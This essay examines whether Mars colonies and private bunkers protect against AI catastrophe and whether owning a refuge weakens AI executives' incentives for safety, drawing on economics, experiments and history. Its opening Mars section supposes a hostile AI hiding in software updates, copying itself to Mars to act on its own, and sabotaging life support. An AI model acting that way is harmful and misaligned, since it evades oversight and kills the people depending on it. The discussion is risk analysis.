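A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A complete AI model would take longer to send because the file is large. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data by laser at 25 megabits a second from 226 million kilometres away, roughly the average distance between Earth and Mars. At that speed, a terabyte would take less than four days to send, while a ship takes six to nine months to make the trip.

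But the AI would probably be on Mars already, as Patel pointed out. A small population in a deadly environment would want software to manage its air, power and robots, and would most likely bring models from Earth. If a model on Earth proved hostile, a copy on Mars would probably have the same flaw.

The settlers could refuse to receive anything from Earth and run only models they had trained themselves. They would lose software updates and medical advice, and would need large data centres of their own. They would also have to cut the link before they knew there was a danger, since an AI that was still hiding could send its code in an ordinary update.

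An AI could kill people more easily on Mars than on Earth, because it would need only access to the life-support controls, not weapons. If someone sabotages the air system of a bunker in Kansas, the occupants can open the door. People on Mars would have no breathable air outside, and a loss of pressure would kill them within minutes.

Musk may still be right that some AIs wouldn't follow people to Mars. An AI that depended on the data centres it was destroying might fail before it got there, and the signal delay would keep it from directly steering machines on Mars from Earth. An AI far more capable than people could get around these limits by sending a copy of itself there to act on its own.

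### Pandemics, wars and asteroids

Distance is a much better defence against disease, including one designed with AI. The voyage to Mars takes six months and would act as a quarantine, since most infections cause symptoms within weeks. A pathogen designed to stay hidden for a year could still get through. A self-sufficient colony would also survive a nuclear war or an asteroid strike on Earth, as long as nobody attacked it.

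Places on Earth could do the same job more easily. The Weinersmiths argue that Earth would still have breathable air, normal gravity and plenty of water after a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact, and this point is hard to rebut. A village in New Zealand or a converted submarine needs far less to keep its people alive than the best imaginable town on Mars.

Mars therefore adds protection mainly against disasters too large for any shelter on Earth but confined to Earth. The industrial gases that worried RAND's researchers might cause one, since they would not affect Mars. A hostile superintelligence is certainly a large enough disaster, but it is the one least likely to stay on Earth.

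A power seizure could also reach Mars, at least at first. Musk has said a colony there would be "part of America", according to IBTimes UK's *'Mars Will Be Part of America'* (2026). The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory on other planets but leaves them in charge of the spacecraft they register and the people aboard. Whoever controlled the United States could also stop the supply ships.

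### SpaceX's dates and the forecasts for AI

Starship, the rocket SpaceX is building for Mars, reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026. It released a batch of communications satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). An engine failure could delay the Moon landing NASA plans for 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *SpaceX's Starship engine failure could impact NASA's moon mission objectives*. In October, Jones (2026) wrote in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that the rocket still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly its planned missions to the Moon and Mars. For example, a Starship bound for Mars would use most of its fuel reaching orbit, where several tankers would have to refill it.

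Musk no longer puts Mars first. In February 2026 he said SpaceX would concentrate on building a city on the Moon, which might take less than 10 years, whereas one on Mars would take more than 20. In December he said he hoped an uncrewed Starship would land on Mars in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

Set beside forecasts for AI, these dates look late:

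| Event | Forecast date | Who said it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Starship lands on the Moon | Late 2028 | Musk, December 2026 |
| AGI | 2030 to 2035 | Hassabis, 2025 |
| AI exceeds all human intelligence combined | 2031 or 2032 | Musk, February 2026 |
| Starship lands on Mars without a crew | 2031 or 2032 | Musk, December 2026 |
| City on the Moon | By about 2036 | Musk, February 2026 |
| City on Mars | After 2046 | Musk, February 2026 |

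By Musk's estimates, the first empty ship would land on Mars at about the time AI overtook humanity as a whole. The city would come at least 14 years later, and might still need supplies. Moving people is slow because the planets line up for the trip only every 26 months. If a thousand ships left each time with 100 passengers aboard each ship, moving a million people would take ten rounds of launches over almost 20 years.

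Musk's Mars dates also tend to slip. In 2017 he aimed to land cargo ships there in 2022. In May 2025, RTÉ reported a plan to send the first ships in 2026 and a crew within four years of their landing. The first landing is now five or six years away again. AI forecasts can slip too, and Musk's have been too early before. But even if AGI arrived ten years later than forecast, Mars would still not have a city.

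Very capable AI might greatly speed up building a Mars colony. In that case, people would have to get through the arrival of such AI safely before they had a backup.

A refuge on the Moon would be ready sooner than one on Mars, but it would offer less protection. Radio signals reach the Moon in just over a second, and a crew can get there in about three days, before most infections would become apparent. Musk also told Patel that he wanted factories on the Moon to make AI satellites and launch them into deep space, so a lunar city could have more AI nearby than most towns on Earth.

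### Would Musk go himself?

A Mars colony could serve as a backup for the species without giving its sponsor an escape. If a million people on Mars survived the end of Earth, Musk's plan would have worked even if he had died on Earth.

In 2018 Musk put his own chance of going to Mars at 70% and suggested a ticket might cost "a couple hundred thousand dollars". He rejected the idea that Mars would be an escape hatch for the rich, saying people were much more likely to die there than on Earth, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Axios Interview* (2018). He was right, and the early settlers would be taking on danger for other people's benefit. By July 2026 Musk, then 55, was vowing to "die in America", IBTimes UK reported. He would be at least 75 when his Martian city was ready.

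People could not count on leaving for Mars in an emergency. Someone who had just missed a departure would wait about two years for the next one, then travel for six to nine months.

Musk has also proposed a backup without people. In the *Tablet* interview, he suggested storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, in case a new dark age made people forget how their technology worked. The Ukrainian site InternetUA notes that he has not explained how future generations would access it. Survivors who had forgotten how to build rockets could not retrieve an archive from the Moon, so it would have to broadcast its contents to radios they could still make. Copies in a few hundred libraries and caves on Earth would be cheaper and much easier to reach.

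## Why might having a refuge weaken an owner's reasons to reduce AI risk?

People who are protected from some of the consequences of a danger have less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, and the usual example is a driver who parks on a rougher street once the car is insured. A refuge could similarly weaken its owner's reasons to reduce AI risk, and if the owner runs an AI company, how careful they are affects everyone else.

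### Bunkers, sprinklers and locks

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two things people can do about a risk besides buying insurance. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller if it happens, and self-protection makes it less likely. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich give the examples of sprinklers, which limit the damage from a fire, and stronger locks, which make a burglary less likely. A bunker is self-insurance, while testing an AI model thoroughly, delaying its release or lobbying for safety rules is self-protection.

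Ehrlich and Becker found that ordinary insurance has two opposite effects on care. It narrows the gap between a good outcome and a bad one, so customers gain less by avoiding the bad one. But an insurer that can see customers taking care may lower their premiums, which gives them a reason to take more care. In a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist, they expected the first effect, known as moral hazard, to be stronger when insurers cannot observe how careful people are. A bunker owner gets no discount for taking care, because the builder's price does not depend on how carefully the owner's company tests its AI models.

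Moral hazard can arise without an insurance company. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) imagine an island that floods every other year. Dikes 6 feet high would cut this to one year in six, and dikes 15 feet high to one year in 11. The island also stores food for flood years. To have 100 pounds ready, it must set aside 20 pounds in each dry year behind the lower dikes, but only 10 behind the higher ones. Higher dikes therefore reduce the food set aside each dry year as well as preventing floods. If the officials in charge of dikes ignore that second benefit, they build too little, and in the model's extreme case they build nothing. Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard". The owner of a finished bunker has already paid for the building, so reducing AI risk can't save him money on it.

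### The incentive formula

Let e be the effort an owner puts into safety, counted in money, and p(e) the chance of a catastrophe, which falls as e rises. L is the owner's own loss if it happens, including whatever value he puts on his life and family. The refuge prevents a share s of that loss, from 0 (useless) to 1 (complete protection). His expected loss is then

p(e) × (1 − s) × L

and the benefit to him of a little more effort is

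−p′(e) × (1 − s) × L

where p′(e) is the slope of p(e). The slope is negative because effort lowers the chance, so the minus sign makes the benefit positive. Without a refuge, s is 0 and the owner gets the whole benefit of his effort. If s is 0.5 he gets half, and at 1 he has no selfish reason to make any effort at all.

The shielded share differs between catastrophes. The table uses invented but reasonable figures for one owner. The last column multiplies the two before it.

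| Catastrophe | Share of expected loss | Shielded share (s) | Part of total incentive removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI | 40% | 0.02 | 0.8% |
| Infrastructure collapse | 30% | 0.3 | 9% |
| Power seizure | 20% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Mass unemployment with unrest | 10% | 0.6 | 6% |
| All four | 100% | | 17.8% |

The refuge removes about 18% of this owner's incentive to reduce AI risk, and half of that reduction comes from the protection it offers against infrastructure collapse. Hostile AI, his largest danger, accounts for less than one percentage point because the refuge would hardly protect him from it.

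The total is right only if safety work lowers the chance of all four catastrophes in the same proportion. Research on keeping AI systems under human control might reduce only the risk of a hostile AI. In that case, an owner who judges his refuge accurately has just 2% less reason to fund the research than someone without a refuge. He has 60% less reason to support better unemployment pay, which might prevent unrest.

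But owners act on what they believe. If this owner thinks his refuge would prevent 60% of his loss whatever happened, he loses 60% of his incentive to reduce the risk, even the risk from hostile AI, although the building is no better than before. An owner who distrusts an excellent bunker would lose less. Sam Altman's remark that none of his structures would help "if AGI goes wrong" suggests, if he meant it, that they have barely affected his reasons to prevent that outcome. Persuading an AI executive that a bunker will protect him from a superintelligence could therefore do a lot of harm to people who don't have one.

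How much riskier the world becomes depends on how quickly extra effort stops paying off. Suppose each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of catastrophe by the same small proportion, k. A selfish owner goes on spending until the last dollar saves him exactly a dollar, which happens when

p = 1 / (k × (1 − s) × L)

If he would have stopped at a 2% chance of catastrophe without a refuge, he stops at about 2.4% with the refuge in the table, and at 5% if he believes it would save 60% of his loss. In this special case his own expected loss, as he sees it, stays the same, because a 5% chance of 40% of the loss equals a 2% chance of all of it. At 5%, people without a refuge face two and a half times the danger they would face at 2%.

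### Does more fear lead to more safety work?

Standard theory only partly supports the idea that frightened owners would pay for both shelters and safety. In the basic model that Courbage and colleagues describe, people who dislike risk more always buy more self-insurance, such as a shelter, but not always more self-protection, such as safety work. A shelter costs money in good times but helps in bad ones. Safety work also costs money in good times, and if the catastrophe happens anyway, the person who paid for it is worse off than if he had done nothing. Under one common model of preferences, people who dislike risk more do spend more on safety as long as the chance of loss is below one half, so fear could still increase that spending when the danger is as unlikely as in these examples.

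The result for shelters also has an exception. A very cautious person might spend less on a shelter that might not work, because buying it makes the worst outcome slightly worse. If it fails, the owner suffers the catastrophe and has also wasted the money. That waste matters little to a billionaire who spends 0.1% of his fortune on a refuge, so he has little financial reason to find out whether it works.

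### What an owner gains by moving fast

The formula treats effort as a simple cost, but the head of an AI company may mainly lose time by working on safety. Suppose delaying a new model by a month would cost him $20 million and lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If he values his own loss at $30 billion, the delay is worth $30 million to him without a refuge and about $25 million with the refuge in the table, so he would delay in either case. If he believed the refuge would prevent 60% of his loss, the delay would be worth only $12 million to him, and he would release the model without the delay.

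A refuge changes an owner's decision to delay releasing a model only when the cost of the delay is fairly close to what the reduction in risk is worth to him. He would release the model with or without a bunker if the delay cost him $500 million, and he would wait either way if it cost $1 million. A large gain from releasing sooner could therefore affect his decision far more than any refuge.

He also has to believe that waiting would help. If a rival would release a similar model a week later, his own delay hardly lowers the chance of catastrophe, and p′(e) is close to zero. Most refuge owners are always in this position because they don't build AI. Steve Huffman could stock his house with food, but as the head of a discussion site he has little control over whether somebody else's model is safe. For such people, a refuge may be a sensible response to a danger they can't do much about, and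 they have little incentive for it to weaken. The moral hazard argument applies mainly to the few people who run AI companies or can influence how governments regulate them.

### Other people's losses

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people besides the owner. A selfish owner ignores their deaths, so his incentive to reduce the risk was far too small even before he bought the refuge, and losing 18% of it adds little to the shortfall. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) show that people generally spend too little on self-protection when part of the benefit goes to others and they cannot coordinate. They propose limiting insurance, for example with a deductible, so that customers still bear some of the loss. A government could not easily limit the protection someone gets from his own bunker.

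An owner who cares about other people has more reason to act. If H is the loss to everyone else and a is the weight he gives it, the benefit he sees in a little more effort becomes

−p′(e) × [(1 − s) × L + a × H]

The refuge reduces only the term containing L. If the owner cares about everyone else combined as much as he cares about himself, so that a × H equals L, the refuge in the table lowers his incentive by 9% instead of 18%, and a believed share of 60% lowers it by 30%. If he cares about everyone else combined nine times as much as himself, the reductions are about 2% and 6%.

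Even with a refuge, most owners would still have a reason to reduce AI risk, because they care about people who would not be inside. A refuge for 20 has room for the owner's children, but probably not for their friends, his old colleagues or most of his cousins. An owner who expected to survive would also still have a conscience. Concern for his reputation would restrain him less than it might seem, because it matters only if enough people are left to blame him. An executive who expected either success or extinction might not worry about his reputation after a failure.

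The analysis so far assumes that *a* is fixed, but owning a refuge might also change how much the owner cares about the people outside it, or how willing the owner is to act on their behalf.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the classic account of how leaving competes with speaking up, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a company, an organisation or a country gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyal members are more likely to stay and try voice first. Leaving is often easier, and the people who leave first may be those who would have complained most effectively. Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and Hirschman suggested that its most demanding customers had switched to the lorries. The railway could operate without their money, and its managers no longer faced their complaints.

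Something similar could happen with private refuges. A rich family with its own well and solar panels has less reason to press the state to protect the power grid, even though it may know the governor and its complaints would carry weight. Its poorer neighbours still need the grid but have less influence.

Exit can also strengthen voice. In East Germany in 1989, as Hirschman later wrote, the flight of thousands of citizens encouraged those who remained to protest. An owner with a home abroad might criticise a government he would otherwise be afraid to offend, which could help if the danger were a seizure of power.

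Hirschman also saw that people can't entirely leave some problems behind. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town where everyone else went to the bad public one. A hostile AI would be much harder to escape, and an owner who understood this would have strong reason to push for reducing the risk. An exit plan that cannot work will keep an owner from speaking up only if he believes it will work.

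### Rushkoff's insulation equation

Hirschman's customers did not cause the decline they were leaving, but Rushkoff thinks the wealthy men who asked him about bunkers were trying to escape damage they were helping to cause. He uses the term "insulation equation" for the problem of whether a person can get rich enough to be shielded from the harm done in getting rich. He compares this to building a car fast enough to outrun its own exhaust.

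The formula above assumes that the refuge is already built. In Rushkoff's version, which he doesn't write as an actual equation, the work that raises the risk also pays for the shelter, so an owner who feared the results of his own work might decide to do more of it. This makes sense only while more money buys more safety, and for most AI catastrophes it soon stops doing so. The first few million dollars buy a well, solar panels, food and a strong door, but the next billion does little to protect the owner from disloyal guards and almost nothing to protect him from a hostile AI. A billionaire can therefore gain very little safety by earning more.

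It is unclear how well the idea describes anyone. The men's worries included solar storms, which nobody causes, and Rushkoff's claim that they were weighing their own responsibility is his interpretation. He also wonders whether the apocalypse is partly an excuse and such people really want to rise above everyone else. If so, they were indifferent before they had bunkers, and taking the bunkers away would not make them more careful.

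### Elites in the HANDY model

A mathematical model of collapsing societies suggests another way that wealth could delay action. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted equations that biologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people as the predator and nature as the prey. HANDY has four variables:

- Commoners, who do all the productive work
- Elites, who produce nothing but control what the Commoners make
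- Nature, meaning resources such as forests and soil that can grow back
- Wealth, the stored surplus that both classes live on

Each class grows through births and shrinks through deaths, and its death rate rises when it gets too little to eat. The other two equations, with C for the number of Commoners, N for Nature and W for Wealth, are

change in N = γN(λ − N) − δCN

change in W = δCN − what Commoners and Elites consume

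Here γ sets how fast Nature regrows, λ is its maximum size, and δ is how much each worker extracts. An Elite normally consumes κ times as much as a Commoner. When Wealth falls below a certain threshold, everyone's consumption shrinks in proportion and Commoners begin to starve. Because Elites start with more, they do not starve until Wealth falls to 1/κ of that threshold. If κ is 100, Elites begin to starve only when Wealth is 99% below the level at which Commoners did.

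In one run with κ at 100 and very few Elites at the start, the society looks sustainable for about 500 years. By then there are enough Elites to use up the stores. The Commoners die out, and the Elites follow because nobody is left to feed them. Motesharrei and colleagues think this "buffer of wealth" helps explain why real elites, such as those of Rome and the Maya, let their societies collapse. They add that opponents of reform could point to the long stable period as a reason to do nothing.

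HANDY's equations show that Elites suffer later. They can't show whether this delay makes Elites careless, because Elites make no decisions in the model and their consumption follows from a value of κ that stays fixed throughout each run. The modellers themselves suggest that late suffering leads to inaction, which is reasonable but fits AI imperfectly. An owner with a year of food would certainly feel an infrastructure collapse later than his neighbours. But the head of an AI company may learn of a danger before anyone else, and a hostile AI might target him first.

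The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose work the HANDY paper cites repeatedly, called it "trivial and deeply flawed" in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*. He objected that the paper never defines collapse and relies on two physics papers for its division of modern society into two classes. He also said there is no evidence that elite consumption brought down any ancient society. Steve Rayner, another anthropologist, pointed out that Chinese civilisation has lasted about 4,000 years. A more sympathetic commentary at Resilience also notes that no attempt was made to match the model to historical data.

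The model's creators present it as a tool for thought experiments, so the lack of a close historical match does not refute it. Tainter's point about evidence is more damaging, because the model's creators use real collapses to support their explanation. For example, they cite Easter Island as a society that may have exhausted its natural resources, but Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) report in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* that recent research has disproved the old story of its population collapse.

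According to Badoual and colleagues, *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (Akhavan and Yorke, 2019) found that letting some Elites become Commoners again can sometimes prevent a population crash in the HANDY model. This works by changing the number of people in each class, not by changing how Elites think about the risks they create. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) applies HANDY to pre-industrial societies and reports that an industrial version is still in development. HANDY is therefore useful for illustrating how a rich minority could feel the effects of a disaster late, but it is very weak evidence about AI executives.

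### How preparing could raise concern

Preparing for a catastrophe might make an owner more careful. Deciding how much insulin to store for his daughter, or which friends to leave out, may make the danger feel more real to him than a percentage in a report did. If the refuge in the table also made him think a catastrophe was 22% more likely, his reasons to reduce the risk would be as strong as before, assuming that his safety work removes a fixed proportion of it. If he believed the refuge would prevent 60% of his loss, his estimate of the risk would have to rise to two and a half times its original level to have the same effect.

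JC Cole, the developer of refuge farms near New York, told Rushkoff that preparing for a calamity takes the same measures as trying to prevent one. His farms are meant to feed their investors in a crisis and to make the region less dependent on long supply chains, so that a breakdown is less likely to become a disaster. Courbage and colleagues describe other spending that has both effects, such as good brakes, which make a car crash less likely and less severe. Cole was trying to sell places on his farms, and his argument does not extend to a private bunker, which does nothing for anyone outside. But an AI executive who paid for manual shut-offs at power stations would protect both himself and everyone else.

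Planning can also lower an owner's confidence in the refuge. The more carefully he plans for the flight, the guards and the spare parts, the more ways he will find that the refuge could fail, and the more reason he will have to prevent the catastrophe. An owner who buys a finished bunker from a brochure and never spends a night in it is more likely to keep believing that it would save him.

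## Is there evidence that refuges make powerful people less careful?

No known study has measured whether a refuge makes the head of an AI company less careful, but the claim is popular. For example, the subtitle of The Nation's *While the Planet Burns* expresses the opinion that the super-rich "prefer bunkers to solutions".

Recent research has looked at companies rather than the people who run them. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the AI risks that large companies acknowledge with experts' estimates of how likely each risk is to cause severe harm by 2030. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 50% chance of doing so, but only about 16% of the top 1,000 companies acknowledged that risk. Most of those companies' leaders presumably have no bunker, so people can easily neglect AI risk without one.

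The closest evidence comes from experiments with students, research on a possible backup for climate policy, and the 1961 American debate over fallout shelters.

### Students who could save themselves

Villagers who expect a flood can build one dam around the whole village, or each can build a small dam around their own house. *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) describes a game based on this choice, played by 160 people at Leiden University in groups of four. Each player received 10 points in each of 10 rounds, and could put them towards group or private protection, or keep them. Protecting the whole group required 160 points, or 40 from each player if split equally. Private protection required between 40 and 80. Players who ended the game with neither kind of protection lost all the points they had kept.

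When private protection cost 80 points, 80% of players relied on the group. When it cost 40, 99% protected themselves, which wasted nothing because a fair share of the shared solution also cost 40. Players wasted points at prices in between, because groups on average chose the shared solution only when private protection cost more than 68 points, or 1.7 times a fair share. At a price of 60, four players who each protected themselves spent 240 points on safety that they could have had for 160.

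In a second experiment, players could fine one another. More groups then reached the shared solution. But generous contributors and players who protected themselves spent so many points punishing each other that groups ended up poorer overall.

In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) studied 50 groups of four, with group protection priced at 180 points. They added baseline rounds in which nobody could buy private protection, and in those rounds 78% of groups paid for group protection. When private protection was available for 45 points, none of the groups whose members had equal resources paid for group protection, though 45 points was again no more than a member's fair share of the group price.

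In half of the groups, two players received 120 points a round and two received 60. These unequal groups are a better model of a world with bunkers, because only the richer players could afford private protection at prices of 65 and 75. Richer players often gave nothing to the group, and they withdrew to private protection when the poorer players contributed less. The poorer players responded by giving more, and they were the ones who most often lost everything.

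Some richer players still contributed to the shared solution, although they did not need it. Even when private protection cost 45 points, 26% of the unequal groups reached the shared solution. The richer players who contributed most tended to have been the most generous to a stranger in a separate test. But in the 2019 experiment, generosity in the same test did not predict how much players spent on protecting themselves. It is therefore unclear whether refuges change the behaviour of selfish owners only.

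Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a similar game with 7,504 students for *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (2026). About 62% of the richer players bought private protection, compared with 32% of the poorer ones. Before the game, participants thought it fair for richer players to put about 43% of their points towards the group, but the richer players gave 31%. Poorer players gave 40%, almost what participants had thought fair for them. The pattern was the same whether players had become rich by lottery or by doing well at a task, so a belief that they had earned their money does not explain it.

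About three-fifths of the groups reached the shared solution. But in most of those groups at least one player had also paid for private protection, and on average a group kept 86 of a possible 240 points. Private protection was available in every game, so the study can't show how much better the groups would have done without it.

### How far students resemble billionaires

The sums in the 2020 experiment were tiny, with 100 points worth €0.50 and players earning an average of €11.60. This may matter less than it seems, because Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, cite research in which the size of the stake made little difference to how people donated, except that at extremely high stakes they stopped giving everything away. The effect of wealth on people's behaviour is also uncertain. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* mentions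 evidence that visible inequality makes the wealthy less cooperative, and other evidence that wealth makes people more generous.

The rules of the games are a bigger problem than the stakes, because private protection in the games always works. The shielded share in the incentive formula is therefore 1, whereas a bunker would save its owner almost nothing if a hostile AI took over. The games are a better guide to how owners might respond to unrest or a short blackout, or how they might behave if they wrongly believed that their bunkers would save them from anything.

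Players also used the same points for both kinds of protection, so whatever they spent on themselves was no longer available to the group. A billionaire who buys a refuge can still afford as much safety research as he likes, so the effect would probably be weaker for him than it was in the games.

Another difference, which works in the opposite direction, is that nobody in the games causes the flood. The head of an AI company can make money by doing something that raises the risk, and having a refuge might make that easier to justify. None of these experiments tested that temptation.

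### Does a climate backup weaken support for cutting emissions?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics worry that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions. People make the same moral hazard argument about bunkers, but researchers have tested it much more thoroughly for geoengineering.

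In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) gave 658 Germans €10 each, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, while those who had also read about geoengineering bought 4.6. That difference could easily have been chance, but after adjusting for people's attitudes and backgrounds, Merk and colleagues estimated a clear increase of about 0.8 offsets. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) object that the adjustment used answers people gave after reading the text, which can bias the result. The increase is doubtful, but the experiment gives no sign of a decrease, even among people who thought geoengineering would work.

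Later studies mostly found no moral hazard from geoengineering. Antoan and colleagues surveyed 2,509 Americans and found no significant change in average support for cutting emissions, though balanced information about geoengineering made people more worried about global warming. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo let 2,284 Americans donate real money to climate charities and detected no moral hazard. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and found little or no effect in either direction.

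Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, found the opposite of moral hazard. Students in groups of three could each spend up to 100 units on preventing a shared loss. They spent 41.0 units when they also had a free but imperfect backup, compared with 32.6 without it. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players feared the backup would be overused, because whoever wanted the most of it decided for everyone and too much of it was harmful. Preventing the loss made overuse less likely. A bunker would not have this effect, because it does not affect the people outside.

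An earlier American study by Raimi and colleagues is the exception to these findings. It found that people supported emission cuts less after reading a highly optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that not much more would be needed. A more moderate description did not have this effect, according to Antoan and colleagues. The exception may be the most relevant finding for refuges, because a shelter company's brochure is much closer to the optimistic description.

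The geoengineering studies can't rule out an effect on AI leaders. Their participants were ordinary people with almost no individual control over the climate. They read about something governments might one day do, whereas a refuge owner has already bought protection. Merk and colleagues warn that policymakers might relax their efforts even if individuals do not.

### The fallout-shelter debate of 1961

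In *Shopping Our Way to Safety*, the sociologist Andrew Szasz makes the general argument about what he calls "inverted quarantine". An ordinary quarantine isolates a sick person to protect everyone else, while in an inverted quarantine people isolate themselves because they think the danger outside has become too big to contain. His examples include bottled water, gated communities and bomb shelters. According to Jeremy Lott's critical review in The New Atlantis, *Shop Till You Drop?*, Szasz argues that these purchases often fail to protect people and also make them less willing to act together.

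Fallout shelters are one historical case. On 25 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy spoke about nuclear war to a television audience that American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom—d* puts at 50 million. The rush to build shelters that followed started an argument about who would get to use them. A theologian concluded in a Jesuit magazine that a Christian could shoot a neighbour who tried to force his way into a shelter. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith read a draft government pamphlet that suggested escaping by boat, and told Kennedy it was "a design for saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats".

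Szasz thinks Americans considered this inverted quarantine and rejected it, since they built hundreds of thousands of shelters rather than millions. He thinks this rejection led to several of the arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Lott replies that many families built in secret, so the true number may be higher. He also suggests, without offering evidence, that Soviet leaders may have signed because they were alarmed to see Americans willing to wait out a nuclear war in backyard shelters.

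There are simpler reasons why the boom ended. According to *The Struggle to Sell Survival*, a history of the home-shelter market, householders doubted that the shelters would work and did not trust the people selling them. Senator Stephen Young of Ohio said in 1961 that in the nuclear age "there can be no realistic civil defense program" (quoted in The American Conservative). Householders could have stopped buying shelters because they thought them useless, without deciding to campaign for a treaty.

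Some critics at the time thought shelters would make the arms race worse. A 1961 article in the Hungarian-American newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó argued that an enemy would respond to shelters by building weapons that could defeat them, and that shelters would make America's threat to use its own weapons more believable. This would be a danger even if no shelter owner became careless.

Private shelters did not visibly reduce the pressure for arms control. In November 1961, near the height of the shelter boom, thousands of women marched against nuclear testing in dozens of American cities. Fear of fallout drove people both to build shelters and to protest. The shelter debate may have added to the pressure by making people imagine a nuclear war in detail, but the campaign for a test ban was already several years old. In 1963, after the much greater scare of the Cuban missile crisis, the United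 States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

Public campaigning against nuclear weapons faded after the treaty, a change the historian Paul Boyer described in *From Activism to Apathy*. This fits Szasz's theory badly. If shelters had been weakening people's will to act, campaigning should have increased once the shelter boom ended.

Lott's best counterexample is the ozone layer. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying it even though health campaigns were telling people to protect themselves with sunscreen. But sunscreen clearly didn't solve the whole problem, because it does nothing for crops or sea life. The example shows that people still act on a threat when their protection is obviously partial, but not what they would do if they thought it was complete.

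Kennedy is a closer comparison for powerful people than a family with a shelter. The Navy built him a bunker on Peanut Island, near his family's Florida home, in December 1961. He later negotiated the test ban, so having a refuge did not stop him from reducing the danger. He may also have known better than most people how little would be left to govern if he ever had to use the bunker.

### Five leaders' safety records

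The table sets five technology leaders' preparations beside what they or their companies have done about AI safety.

| Leader | Known preparations | Support for safety measures | Resistance to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Supplies and land by 2016; reinforced basements | Asked the Senate in 2023 to license powerful AI | OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024; he called approval before release "disastrous" in 2025 |
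| Elon Musk | No known shelter; plans for Mars | Signed a 2023 call for a six-month pause; backed the California bill | Founded the AI company xAI in 2023 |
| Peter Thiel | New Zealand passport; homes abroad | Early donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute | Warned in 2025 that fear of AI could lead to a tyrannical world government |
| Reid Hoffman | None confirmed | Helped fund research on AI ethics in 2017 | His 2025 book favours releasing AI widely and fixing problems as they appear |
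| Mark Zuckerberg | Shelter on Kauai | Meta signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 | Called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in 2017; Meta refused to sign a European AI code in 2025 |

The entries in the third column differ greatly in how much commitment they required. Signing a safety pledge is weak evidence that a company is careful. In Seoul, 20 companies including OpenAI and Meta promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not.

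Altman owned his supplies and land both when he asked for licensing and when he later argued against government approval, so owning them can't explain why his position changed. By 2025, OpenAI had more rivals and a new administration in Washington wanted fewer rules. Either of these could better explain the change.

Musk has supported more safety rules than the others but builds powerful AI anyway. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Thiel's change seems to come more from ideology, since he appears to fear a world government more than AI. Zuckerberg has the best-documented shelter of the five, but if he believes AI will go well, he would see little reason to slow down with or without the shelter.

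People without known refuges also build dangerous technology. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and his company still trains some of the world's strongest models. Competition alone may explain this. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a mathematical model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a certain size, the firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

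AI leaders' proposals for sharing AI wealth suggest that foreign homes have not made them indifferent to unrest. This is some evidence against the moral hazard argument, which implies that refuges and foreign homes should especially weaken owners' interest in preventing unrest, because they protect owners relatively well from it. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour, and Musk has called for "universal HIGH INCOME" payments, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Amodei has urged billionaires to support a good tax on AI wealth, warning that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob". However, these proposals have cost the leaders very little so far.

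### Why five cases cannot settle the matter

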